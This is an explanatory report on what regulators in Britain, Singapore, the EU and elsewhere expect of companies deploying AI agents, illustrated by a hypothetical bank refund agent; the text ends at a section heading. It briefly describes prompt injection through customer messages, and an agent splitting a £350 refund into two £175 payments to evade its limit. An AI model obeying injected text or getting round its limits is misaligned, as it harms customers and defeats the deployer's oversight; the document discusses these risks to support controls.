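# What regulators and compliance teams expect of companies that deploy autonomous AI agents

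## What AI agents do in companies, and who sets expectations for them

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. It is built on a language model, a system that learned from large amounts of text to produce text. Companies use agents to write code, search internal documents, answer customers and, less often, move money. The organisation that uses an agent in its own work is the deployer, and the one that developed it and supplies it under its own name is the provider. They are often different firms. Before switching an agent on, and for as long as it runs, the deployer has to check that it complies with the law, supervisors' expectations and the company's own rules. This check is called a compliance review, and regulators in several countries spent much of 2026 writing down what they think it should include.

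An ordinary, hypothetical example is a bank that uses an agent to handle refunds. Customers write in about duplicate charges or fees they dispute. The agent reads their messages and account records, decides whether the bank owes them money, and can refund up to £200 on its own. Larger refunds require a member of staff. The agent handles 50,000 cases a month. If it got 1% of them wrong, it would make 500 mistakes a month, and if each cost the bank the full £200, the monthly total would be £100,000.

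### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), provides a good list of an agent's components. IMDA acknowledges at the start that there is no settled definition of an agent.

An agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces the next step. Instructions in ordinary language set out the model's role and limits, and memory holds information from earlier in the case or from earlier cases. A simple chatbot can have all of these. An agent also plans, because developers have trained the model to lay out a series of steps, and it has tools, which are pieces of software the model can call to look up an account, write to a database or send a payment. Agents connect to tools and to one another through common formats called protocols, such as the Model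 Context Protocol for tools and the Agent2Agent Protocol for other agents. In its May 2026 version, IMDA added two parts for safety and reliability. The first is controls, meaning access limits, automatic filters known as guardrails, and human approvals, and the second is logging and monitoring.

How reliably a rule is enforced depends on which part of the system holds it. If the bank writes the £200 limit into the refund agent's instructions, the model will probably keep to it most of the time. The bank can instead build the limit into the payment tool, which then rejects anything larger no matter what the model produces. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval in the system itself where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

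For a compliance team, the main difference between agents and earlier AI tools is that agents act. If a chatbot gets a refund rule wrong, someone still has to act on its answer before any money moves, but an agent that issues refunds can make the same mistake and send the money itself. Besides reading a sample of answers, reviewers therefore need to know which tools the agent can call, whose credentials it uses, and which of its actions the company can undo.

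IMDA regards the underlying risks as familiar. Agents have the security holes of ordinary software and make the errors of language models, including inventing facts, but these problems appear in new places. A model can call a tool that does not exist, choose the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input. The bank's agent, for example, might send the correct refund to the wrong account. An early mistake can also grow as later steps build on it. In IMDA's example, an invented stock figure leads a supply-chain agent to order far too much or too little. Agents also work so fast that a person watching may not catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

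Another risk is prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Any customer can try this on the refund agent, because it reads messages from the public.

### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy, which people often conflate when they call an agent "powerful". Action-space is the set of actions the agent can take, given its tools, credentials and limits. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself when and how to act, without a person approving each step.

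An agent can have a lot of autonomy and a small action-space, or the reverse. IMDA illustrates both cases with a software engineering agent. In the first, the agent can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change files or reach outside systems. In the second, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure.

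To map an action-space, a reviewer asks which systems the agent can reach (a sealed test environment, the company's own systems, outside services) and whether it can only read there or also write. The refund agent reads messages and account records and writes payments, but it has no tool for closing an account. This list is much harder to write for a computer-use agent, which operates a browser and a desktop and can do nearly anything a person could do there.

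Autonomy depends partly on instructions, since an agent following a detailed procedure has less to decide than one told to use its judgment. It also depends on how closely people are involved. IMDA distinguishes four levels, which it adapted from work at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute:

1. Agent proposes, human operates: a person reviews and approves every action.
2. Agent and human collaborate: the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
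3. Agent operates, human approves: the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, for instance before deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
4. Agent operates, human observes: the agent completes its task without approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The refund agent issues £40 refunds without anyone's approval, so if most disputed charges are small, most of its actions are at the fourth level, even though the agent is nominally at the third. A reviewer will learn more by asking for the level of each action than for the level of the agent.

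IMDA sorts the harm that agents can cause into five kinds. Erroneous actions are mistakes, such as refunding the wrong amount. Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's scope or authority, as when the refund agent sends £350 without approval or gets round its limit with two payments of £175. Biased or unfair actions might include refunding more readily when a customer writes fluent English. Data breaches include both exposing sensitive data and manipulating it, for example by corrupting an account record. Disruption to connected systems could be a flood of requests that stalls the bank's payment system.

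The first two kinds need to be distinguished carefully. The £350 refund is a failure even if the customer was owed exactly that amount, because the bank had reserved the decision for a person. A test that only compares refunds with what customers were owed would count it as a success.

A bank with one agent will probably soon have several, and version 1.5 of IMDA's framework added a discussion of what can go wrong between them. In one example, a customer-support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold, so the two conflict even though each is doing its job. IMDA also warns that several agents together can behave in ways that testing each one alone would not predict, though it adds that researchers are still working out how far such risks differ in kind from those of a single agent.

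### How much authority companies have handed over

Few British financial firms have gone as far as the refund agent. The best evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. They published it on 26 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The survey drew responses from 196 firms, and 105 of them answered in full, including the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

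Firms give their agents different degrees of autonomy. The most common use was decision support, at 80% of firms. About 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or two of the 105 firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and finish actions with limited human involvement at the time.

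These figures are overlapping shares of firms, so they don't measure what share of agents act without a person deciding. A firm with one cautious pilot counts the same as a firm with hundreds of agents, and the number of systems varies widely between firms. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that the ten largest users accounted for 43% of all the AI systems that respondents reported.

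The 2% figure is almost certainly too low as an estimate of the share of firms whose agents take some actions without approval. It would not include the refund agent, which has a fixed limit and so would fall in the 46% or the 22%, but could still make thousands of payments a month that nobody looked at first. An agent that needs approval for certain actions presumably takes its other actions without it, so the share is at least 22%. How much higher it is depends on how many of the rule-bound agents wait for a person, which the published categories don't show. Many of the unapproved actions will be trivial.

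Productivity and coding agents were the most widely deployed. About 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. The refund agent does two of these things, since it initiates payments and approves customer outcomes.

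Controls were less common after launch than before it. Of the firms that answered in full, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leakage or periodic reviews. Firms also knew much less about third-party systems than about their own. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding of their in-house systems, compared with 24% for third-party systems.

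The two regulators present these findings as evidence about the participating firms, not the whole sector. Firms willing to fill in the long questionnaire may also have more AI to report.

Surveys elsewhere give quite different numbers. The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government for *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026). It found 83% using agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as document summaries, 60% for customer-facing tasks, and 21% letting agents initiate financial transactions, more than double the British ceiling of 9%. EY's sample reaches well beyond regulated finance, which may explain much of the gap. EY also sells advice on AI governance. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 local affiliates in July and August 2026 and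 found 30% using agents and 25% piloting them, as reported in HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The gap between that 30% and Britain's 80% could reflect differences in what each regulator counts as an agent as much as any difference in caution.

### Law, guidance, frameworks and standards

A deployer will meet four kinds of instrument, and the practical difference between them is what happens to a company that ignores one.

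| Kind of instrument | Examples | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | The EU AI Act; UK consumer and data protection law | Fines, orders to change or stop, and in some cases claims by people who suffered harm |
| Supervisors' guidance | The FCA's observations on good and poor AI practice; the UK competition authority's guidance on AI agents and consumer law | Usually no penalty for departing from the guidance itself, but the supervisor can enforce the rules behind it |
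| Voluntary frameworks | Singapore's framework for agentic AI; the trade body UK Finance's report on responsible AI governance | No legal penalty, unless a contract or a supervisor turns the recommendation into a duty |
| Certifiable standards | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI | No certificate, and perhaps no sale to customers who insist on one |

The second row is easy to underrate. The FCA has not asked for new powers over AI. Legal 500 reports that its head, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October 2026 that the priority was to make full use of the powers the FCA already has. Its publications on AI therefore mostly explain how existing rules apply, such as the Consumer Duty, which obliges financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to their customers. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) lists inadequate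 testing of automated customer journeys before launch among the poor practices in the FCA's October observations. Disregarding those observations does not itself break the law. But if a bank launches its refund agent untested and customers lose money, it will have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm, because its regulator had already described the problem in print.

The FCA then set expectations specifically for AI agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA wants firms to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks those systems create and what controls they need, both in real time and under stress.

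Several authorities can oversee the same agent. The refund agent handles personal data, so it concerns data protection authorities. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* notes that those of France, Britain and Spain have all published on agents. The refund agent also deals with consumers, so it concerns the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) too. In guidance updated on 30 October 2026, the CMA advises businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI where this could affect their decisions, test whether agents respect consumer rights, and maintain regular human oversight.

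Singapore has the fullest voluntary framework. IMDA launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, building on a general AI governance framework from 2020, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and is arranged under four headings.

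The first is to assess and bound the risks upfront. IMDA judges risk by impact and likelihood. Impact rises with sensitive data, write access, actions that are hard to reverse and a setting that tolerates little error. Likelihood rises with autonomy, complex tasks, exposure to outside systems and dependence on an outside supplier. The refund agent carries several of these risks because it pays out money, sees personal records and reads whatever the public sends it, though its low limit and fixed purpose reduce them. IMDA adds that a fixed workflow suits some jobs better than an agent, and a bank might well find that true of its simplest refunds.

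The second heading is making humans meaningfully accountable. A company allocates responsibilities and sets checkpoints where an agent must stop until a person approves the next action. The third heading, technical controls and processes, covers testing before launch, a gradual roll-out and monitoring afterwards. The fourth is end-user responsibility, which means that users should know what the agent can do and what data it sees, and staff should keep the skills to do the work themselves. IMDA intends companies to work through all four repeatedly, so that they revisit the risk assessment when monitoring finds an anomaly.

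Much of this material calls for "responsible" use of AI, but the term does not name a single legal standard. IMDA writes of responsible deployment, UK Finance of responsible AI governance, and Hong Kong's securities regulator of applying AI responsibly. HK01 reports that the Hong Kong regulator wants controls in proportion to an application's permissions and potential impact, and does not ask for a person to approve every output or action. A bank could meet that expectation and still owe a customer in London something more specific under the Consumer Duty.

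Regulatory differences already affect firms that work across borders. At roundtables held in late 2025 and summarized in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants from banks and insurers pointed to gaps between the British approach, American supervisory guidance on models and the EU AI Act. They reported higher compliance costs, slower adoption and uses of AI that they could not extend from one country to another. Even so, most saw no need yet for detailed British rules specific to AI.

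## Who is responsible for what an agent does

Suppose the bank's refund agent turns down a customer whom the bank owes £60. The bank bought the agent from a vendor, which built it on a language model rented from a third company. Nobody on the bank's staff saw the case. The customer will complain to the bank, and British regulators expect the bank to take responsibility for the decision. The bank can't send the customer to the vendor or excuse the refusal by saying that the agent decided on its own.

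Regulators broadly agree on that rule but base it on different legal grounds. Those grounds affect who is held responsible (the firm, a named executive, sometimes the supplier) and what defences they can raise.

### How regulators reach the rule

The CMA and the FCA belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, published by the four regulators on 31 March 2026, states that an agent's autonomy does not remove an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law. It also states that it should not be taken as a sign of any member's current or future policy. That caveat matters much less for the point about responsibility, which restates existing law, than for the paper's speculation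 about future agents.

Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, a business is responsible for what an agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. If a shop assistant wrongly tells a customer that she can't return a faulty kettle, the shop can't defend itself by showing that its staff handbook has the right answer. Nor can a business defend itself by showing that it gave an agent the right instructions.

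The CMA expects a business to take appropriate steps to train its agent to follow consumer law, or to check that the supplier has done so, and warns that a business that does neither may break the law. In one of the CMA's examples, an agent that processes refunds has to apply customers' statutory rights, such as those covering faulty goods, and any extra rights the business has promised, such as a longer returns period. If a shop allows returns for 60 days and its agent sometimes refuses them on day 40, the CMA expects someone with appropriate experience to notice this when reviewing the agent's exchanges, and the shop to correct the prompts or workflow quickly.

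The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, according to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). But since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide, without going to court first, that a business broke the consumer law the guidance covers. It can order compensation. It can also fine the business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Moving At Pace*.

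A bank needs permission to offer regulated services, and that permission comes with obligations. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, leaves those obligations with the firm and its senior managers whether the firm builds an AI system or buys it, as The Paypers reports. The FCA's October examples of good and poor practice also cover AI embedded in another system, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). A bank could unknowingly acquire an agent through a routine upgrade to its customer-service software and owe its customers the same care as if it had commissioned one. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) therefore advises firms to map the AI they get through service providers as well as their own.

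The supplier may also need authorisation. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that a business does not escape financial regulation by describing itself as a technology provider. Whether it is regulated depends on what its agent does. Payment services, credit broking and financial advice are among the activities that may need permission. A vendor that only supplies the bank with refund software probably doesn't need permission, but one whose agent recommends loans to the public may well need it.

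For personal data, the main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the refund agent, that is the bank. The DRCF expects the controller to become harder to identify as agents exchange and combine data without human oversight. Malcolm (2026), an ICO executive director, wrote in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities* that organisations developing or integrating consumer-facing agents, as well as those deploying them, must be able to demonstrate how they comply with data protection law, and must keep doing so after launch. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

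Ofcom's role depends on what kind of service the agent provides. If a retailer's shopping assistant also searches other retailers' websites, it might count as a search service under the Online Safety Act. The company providing it would then have to assess the risk that users come across illegal content, a duty few retailers will have considered.

Supervision rules lead to a similar result for American brokerage firms. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, requires each firm to maintain a system for supervising its "associated persons" that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. Associated persons are people, so an agent doesn't become one when a firm gives it a broker's tasks. But the firm must still supervise the staff who deploy and rely on the agent, and a system that ignored what their software was doing would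 probably not count as reasonably designed. FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists several risks that such a system would need to address. Agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, mishandle sensitive data, or lack the knowledge a specialised task requires. They may also reach a result through so many steps that it is hard to trace how they got there.

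### When the customer has an agent too

All of this assumes that the agent works for the business. On 30 October 2026 the four British regulators in the DRCF published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on "personal AI agents", which shop, book and deal with companies on a customer's behalf.

Regulators had few ready answers about responsibility. They asked businesses to consider how consumers will know when an agent is acting for them, how consumers give it permission, who is responsible if something goes wrong and how to put things right, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). Existing law still applies, but it won't always identify a single responsible company. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know about agentic AI*, written for the consumer group Which?, Downes says a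 retailer is clearly responsible for its own agent, but it is less clear who is responsible when a general AI platform such as ChatGPT sends a shopper to a fraudulent retailer.

A customer's personal agent might write to a bank to claim a refund and ask for the money to go to a new account. If the bank pays and the customer never authorised the request, the money may have gone to a stranger. In its November expectations, the FCA asks firms to prepare for such contacts by working out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. It also expects firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on by accepting them. For now, the FCA has left that decision to firms.

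### What "reasonable steps" asks of an executive

At financial firms in Britain, some of the responsibility also falls on individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a firm assigns areas of its business to named executives, who answer to the regulator for them. If a bank uses an agent to handle refunds, one of these executives will be responsible for the area in which the agent works.

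According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, the FCA expects that person to take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks that AI creates in her area. This includes overseeing the agent effectively and making sure that controls and escalation procedures suit the risks.

The phrase sets a different test from the one the bank faces. If the agent wrongly refuses 500 customers in a month, the bank owes each of them a remedy however careful it was. The executive's position depends on her own conduct. She would be in trouble if she had approved the agent without asking how often it got refunds wrong, or had seen complaints rising and done nothing. She would be in a much better position if she had asked for tests and acted on them, even if the agent still made mistakes. The sanctions she could face from the FCA include fines, public censure,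 prosecution and a ban from regulated work.

The FCA has not published a checklist of reasonable steps for agents, and probably won't, since what is reasonable depends on the agent. Its October examples give some idea of what it expects. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to seek information and expertise they lack. The failures included some firms deploying AI tools before deciding who governed them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge a decision, and arrangements the firms added later left gaps in accountability. According to Mondaq's account of the publication, a firm should be able to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it.

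PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* offers a more usable test. The accountable executive should understand the agent's purpose, constraints, key drivers, limitations and warning signs well enough to challenge its use, and to act when it misbehaves. For the refund agent, she should know that it can pay up to £200 on its own, whether the payment tool enforces that limit, which kinds of dispute the agent handles badly, and what error rate would make her switch it off. She doesn't need to know how the model works inside. A busy executive could meet this test, though it is a consultancy's reading and the FCA might ask for more.

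### Model developer, vendor and deployer

Other companies hold much of the information the executive needs. Three of them contributed to the refund agent, and each sees and controls a different part of it.

| Company | What it controls | What it can know | What it may never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model is trained, when a new version replaces it, limits built into the service | Results of its own tests, and failures common to many customers | The bank's refund policy, or what happened to a particular customer |
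| Agent vendor | The agent's design, its standard instructions, the tools and logs it comes with | How the agent performs across its clients | How the model was trained, or whether the bank's records are correct |
| Deployer (the bank) | Which accounts and payment systems the agent can reach, its limits, who reviews its work | Its own customers, complaints and losses | Why the model chose one step over another |

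The division of responsibilities between vendor and deployer varies from one deal to the next. A large bank might build its own agent on a rented model and so take on the vendor's work, while a small lender might use a finished product and change little beyond the spending limit. *Designing Loyalty*, an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, points out that the developer, the deployer or the end user may set how much the agent does without asking, with direct consequences for the people affected. If the vendor ships the agent with approvals switched off and the bank never checks the setting, the vendor has in effect decided how closely the bank supervises its own refunds.

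When something goes wrong, each company can have a plausible reason to blame another. In the £60 refund case, the developer may have released a new version of the model that handles fee disputes more strictly. The vendor may have cut a sentence about duplicate charges when it shortened the agent's instructions. The bank's account records may have been out of date. Quite possibly all three happened, and none would have caused the refusal alone. The DRCF calls this the "many hands" problem, in which accountability is split among model providers, system providers and deployers.

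The DRCF suggests giving each company the work it is in a position to do. The model provider might build the basic tools for monitoring, logging and emergency shutdown, the system provider would adapt them to the risks of a particular use, and the deployer would oversee the agent and report problems while it runs. This division of labour is sensible, but the DRCF doesn't say what happens when one company fails to do its part. The EU AI Act goes further by giving providers and deployers separate legal duties.

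Some firms that responded to the DRCF's call for views asked British regulators to consider the responsibilities of companies that develop the underlying models and agents, including for fraud. Several suggested requiring firms to govern their AI supply chains, with checks on whether each component is intact, whether the components work together and how a fault in one would spread to the rest. Respondents also worried that when errors cascade from one agent to others, the source may be hard to find by the time anyone notices. The DRCF speculates that companies might one day use "transparency agents" to keep an audit trail of what other agents did.

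### What contracts can and can't fix

Until regulators divide responsibility more firmly, companies have to divide it by contract. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) sets out terms for a business that integrates another company's agent, and the refund agent example shows what each term would do.

The contract would begin by listing the systems and data the agent may use, the actions it may take and the points at which it needs approval from a customer or member of staff. At the bank, the agent may read messages and account records and pay refunds of up to £200. The contract would authorize nothing else, and the two companies could consult the list when they disagree about whether the agent exceeded its authority.

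Suppliers often have a general right to update their service, and the article warns that this may give them a good deal of control over matters that affect the customer's regulatory position. If the vendor added a feature that lets the agent close accounts, the bank would want notice, a chance to test the feature and the right to refuse it. It would want the same for an update that removes a confirmation step, which is easy to miss because the agent gains no new tool.

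Access to records is perhaps the most valuable contract term, because without records the bank can't reconstruct what happened. The contract should specify which records each company can see to establish what a user instructed, what the agent did and which controls were working. The bank can then answer a complaint or a regulator without depending on the vendor's goodwill. Other terms settle who may suspend a feature and what happens to actions in progress, such as refunds the agent began just before the bank halted it.

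In the last group, the companies agree who pays to investigate and correct errors, including errors that result from a change the bank never approved. For example, a vendor might agree to reimburse the bank if a fault in the vendor's payment tool lets the agent exceed the £200 limit.

None of this changes what the bank owes its customers. If the vendor's fault costs customers £100,000, the bank has to compensate them whether or not the vendor reimburses it, and it bears the loss if the vendor goes bankrupt. A small deployer may not get these terms. A developer that serves thousands of companies with one model has little reason to let each of them veto an update, although it could notify them all.

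Many large corporate buyers now forbid their suppliers to use agentic AI at all, according to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*, which describes the clause as almost boilerplate. The article objects that such a ban also covers a supplier that uses an agent to schedule its own deliveries, with no access to the buyer's data. The objection seems right, and a clause based on what the agent can access would work better. The article's evidence for what buyers lose through bans is weaker. It cites a productivity gain of roughly 15% that the DRCF took from a study of customer support, but that study looked at a generative AI assistant, not agents that act on their own.

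### Can a firm answer for a model it can't inspect?

Even with good contracts, the bank would still be using a model whose workings it can't see. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (Seers and Ridley, 2025) quotes Martin Dowdall, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, who doubted that the average banker understands what such systems take into account. The survey figures in the previous section partly support him, since only 24% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of their third-party systems.

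Regulators hold the firm responsible even when it cannot fully explain how its model works. This is consistent because they mostly do not ask for that explanation. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA, in its October publication, accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail. The FCA criticised firms that concentrated on explaining how a model works when they should have been demonstrating good outcomes for customers.

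Access to the model's inner workings would be of limited help, because a language model consists of billions of numbers and even its developer can't tell from them how it will treat a particular fee dispute. Developers find out largely by testing, which a deployer can do too. The bank can also restrict the agent's actions and check its decisions. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong decisions from 1% to 3%, or from 500 to 1,500 of the 50,000 monthly cases. Staff who check 1,000 random cases a month should then find about 30 errors instead of about 10. That increase is too large to be explained by chance, and staff can detect it without knowing anything about the update.

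British bank supervisors already expect something similar for models in general. *Agent Risk Management*, a post on a personal blog, lists the five principles of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness: identifying models and classifying their risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The post describes this pattern as useful for agents even where the label "model risk" doesn't quite fit. Most of the principles are easy to apply to agents. Independent validation is harder for a rented model, because the bank can validate the refund agent in its own setting but has to rely on the developer's account of much of the model's earlier development.

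Industry's objections are mainly practical. Respondents to the DRCF said that monitoring every step several agents take together is impractical, and suggested a risk-based approach that concentrates on outputs and outcomes. This is close to what the FCA already asks for, but the two sides would still differ over cases where a bad outcome takes a long time to appear. The bank can count wrong refunds within a month, but a customer who follows an agent's poor pension advice may not discover the problem for twenty years, when sampling outcomes would be too late to protect her.

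A second objection is that some controls may depend on what third parties can offer. JPMorgan Chase raised this in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, and asked for descriptions of good practice that are concrete enough to use but don't prescribe technical methods. One practice it recommends is being able to attribute an action to the agent that took it. If a vendor's product runs under an employee's login and keeps no separate record, the bank can't distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

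The trade body UK Finance (2025) went further and warned against introducing more regulation or guidance on agents prematurely. It wanted regulators to address only specific points of genuine uncertainty, for fear of slowing useful products. It made this argument in November 2025, before most of the British guidance described here was published. The guidance published since then largely explains existing duties, roughly as UK Finance asked, but does not resolve the supplier problem.

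The rule holds despite these objections, but regulators rarely spell out one consequence. A firm is still responsible if it can't get the records, notice of changes or controls it needs from a supplier, so its remaining choice is to give the agent less to do. The bank could let the agent draft refund decisions and have staff make them, or cut the limit from £200 to £20. This is reasonable when the firm has the choice, but it is harder on small firms, which have the least influence over suppliers and the fewest staff to take the work back.

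### Decisions so far

Regulators and lawyers tend to cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which came up in the responses to the DRCF. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a passenger who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

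The decision fits the British rule, but it is weak authority on its own. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts even in Canada. The chatbot also only gave information, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. A court might find it harder to decide who is responsible if several companies had built and configured an agent and the customer sued more than one of them.

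In Britain, the CMA's early uses of its new fining powers involved practices that don't require AI. *Moving At Pace* reports that in April 2026 the CMA fined AA Driving School £4.2 million for leaving a compulsory £3 booking fee out of its advertised prices, and ordered it to refund over £760,000 to some 80,000 learner drivers. The CMA fined another business £720,000 over automatic opt-in charges. The AA case still suggests how large the effects of an agent's mistake could be, since a £3 charge led to a fine and refunds of this size after the business repeated it tens of thousands of times.

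With personal agents, the regulators have so far put pressure on the provider before and around launch. In a letter to ministers on 16 November 2026, the DRCF's members said they expect firms to approach them early and meet the applicable requirements before a product goes on sale. Meta brought its Muse agent to Britain later that month. Legal 500 reports that Meta changed its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO. The British version can chase refunds and renew car insurance, but it launched without access to users' bank balances, which the American version has. According to Cyprus Mail, Meta wants to connect the agent to British banking services only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any necessary licences.

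## How an agent's use decides its legal duties

When a bank is responsible for an AI agent, its specific duties depend mainly on what it uses the agent for. Using the agent to refund duplicate charges brings few special duties, but if the bank uses the same software to help decide who gets a mortgage, European law adds many more. Compliance teams therefore list the company's agents, record what each is for and whom its actions affect, and then look up the duties that apply.

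Each entry should describe one use, because the same product can have several. If a bank's refunds team and personnel department both use the same vendor's agent, the bank needs two entries. The four entries below are for a British bank that also serves customers in Ireland. The EU's AI Act can apply to this bank because the Act covers companies outside the EU whose systems produce output for use there.

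| What the agent does | Whom it affects | Likely position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds disputed charges of up to £200 | Customers | Not high-risk, but customers must know it is an AI |
| Assesses whether people can repay a mortgage | Loan applicants | High-risk |
| Ranks job applications | Candidates | High-risk |
| Finds and fixes faults in the bank's code | Programmers, and customers if a fix goes wrong | Usually not high-risk, and programmers probably know it is an AI |

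### How agents fit into the AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both already cover it. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. For now, a company classifies an agent as it would any other AI system.

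The Act bans a few practices outright. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. Few business uses come close to breaching these bans, and classifying a use mostly means deciding whether it is high-risk.

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a machine, or a safety component of one. This rarely applies to agents that do office work. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The specific use must be listed, not just the area. For example, ranking job candidates is listed, but checking a job advert for discriminatory wording is not.

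The main guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. According to the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy (2026), the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, so a company that departs from the draft should write down a good reason.

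### The refund agent and the credit agent

Annex III covers AI systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score. The refund agent does neither, because it decides whether the bank charged a customer correctly, not whether she could repay a loan.

The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but this is an inference, because none of the draft's credit and insurance examples is about refunds. The European Commission doesn't count customer support for credit applicants or systems that handle complaints after a loan decision as high-risk, as long as they don't assess creditworthiness themselves. It also excludes systems that check health insurance claims and calculate how much to pay, which resemble the refund agent and often involve larger sums.

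Now suppose the bank gives the same software access to applicants' income and payment history and asks it who could repay a mortgage. This use is high-risk whether the agent produces a number, a ranking or a label such as "good prospect", and even if another company makes the final lending decision. Systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud are exempt. The draft also excludes some credit as non-essential, such as travel loans and premium credit cards.

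A bank can move into a high-risk use without buying anything new. For example, a manager might let the refund agent, which handles many complaints about overdraft fees, raise a customer's overdraft limit when her income looks high enough. The agent would then be assessing creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. The agent also passes refunds above £200 to staff. Assigning them to whoever is available doesn't affect its class, but Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, notes that the draft treats allocating work by criteria such as responsiveness to customers as high-risk. An agent that sent difficult cases to the employees with the best response times could therefore fall under the employment part of the list.

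A telephone version of the agent might try to detect when callers are angry. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the European Commission's draft guidelines on emotion recognition to affect call centres that measure satisfaction (*European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*, 2026). A company could not avoid the rule by calling the result an "angry attitude" instead of an emotion.

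### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

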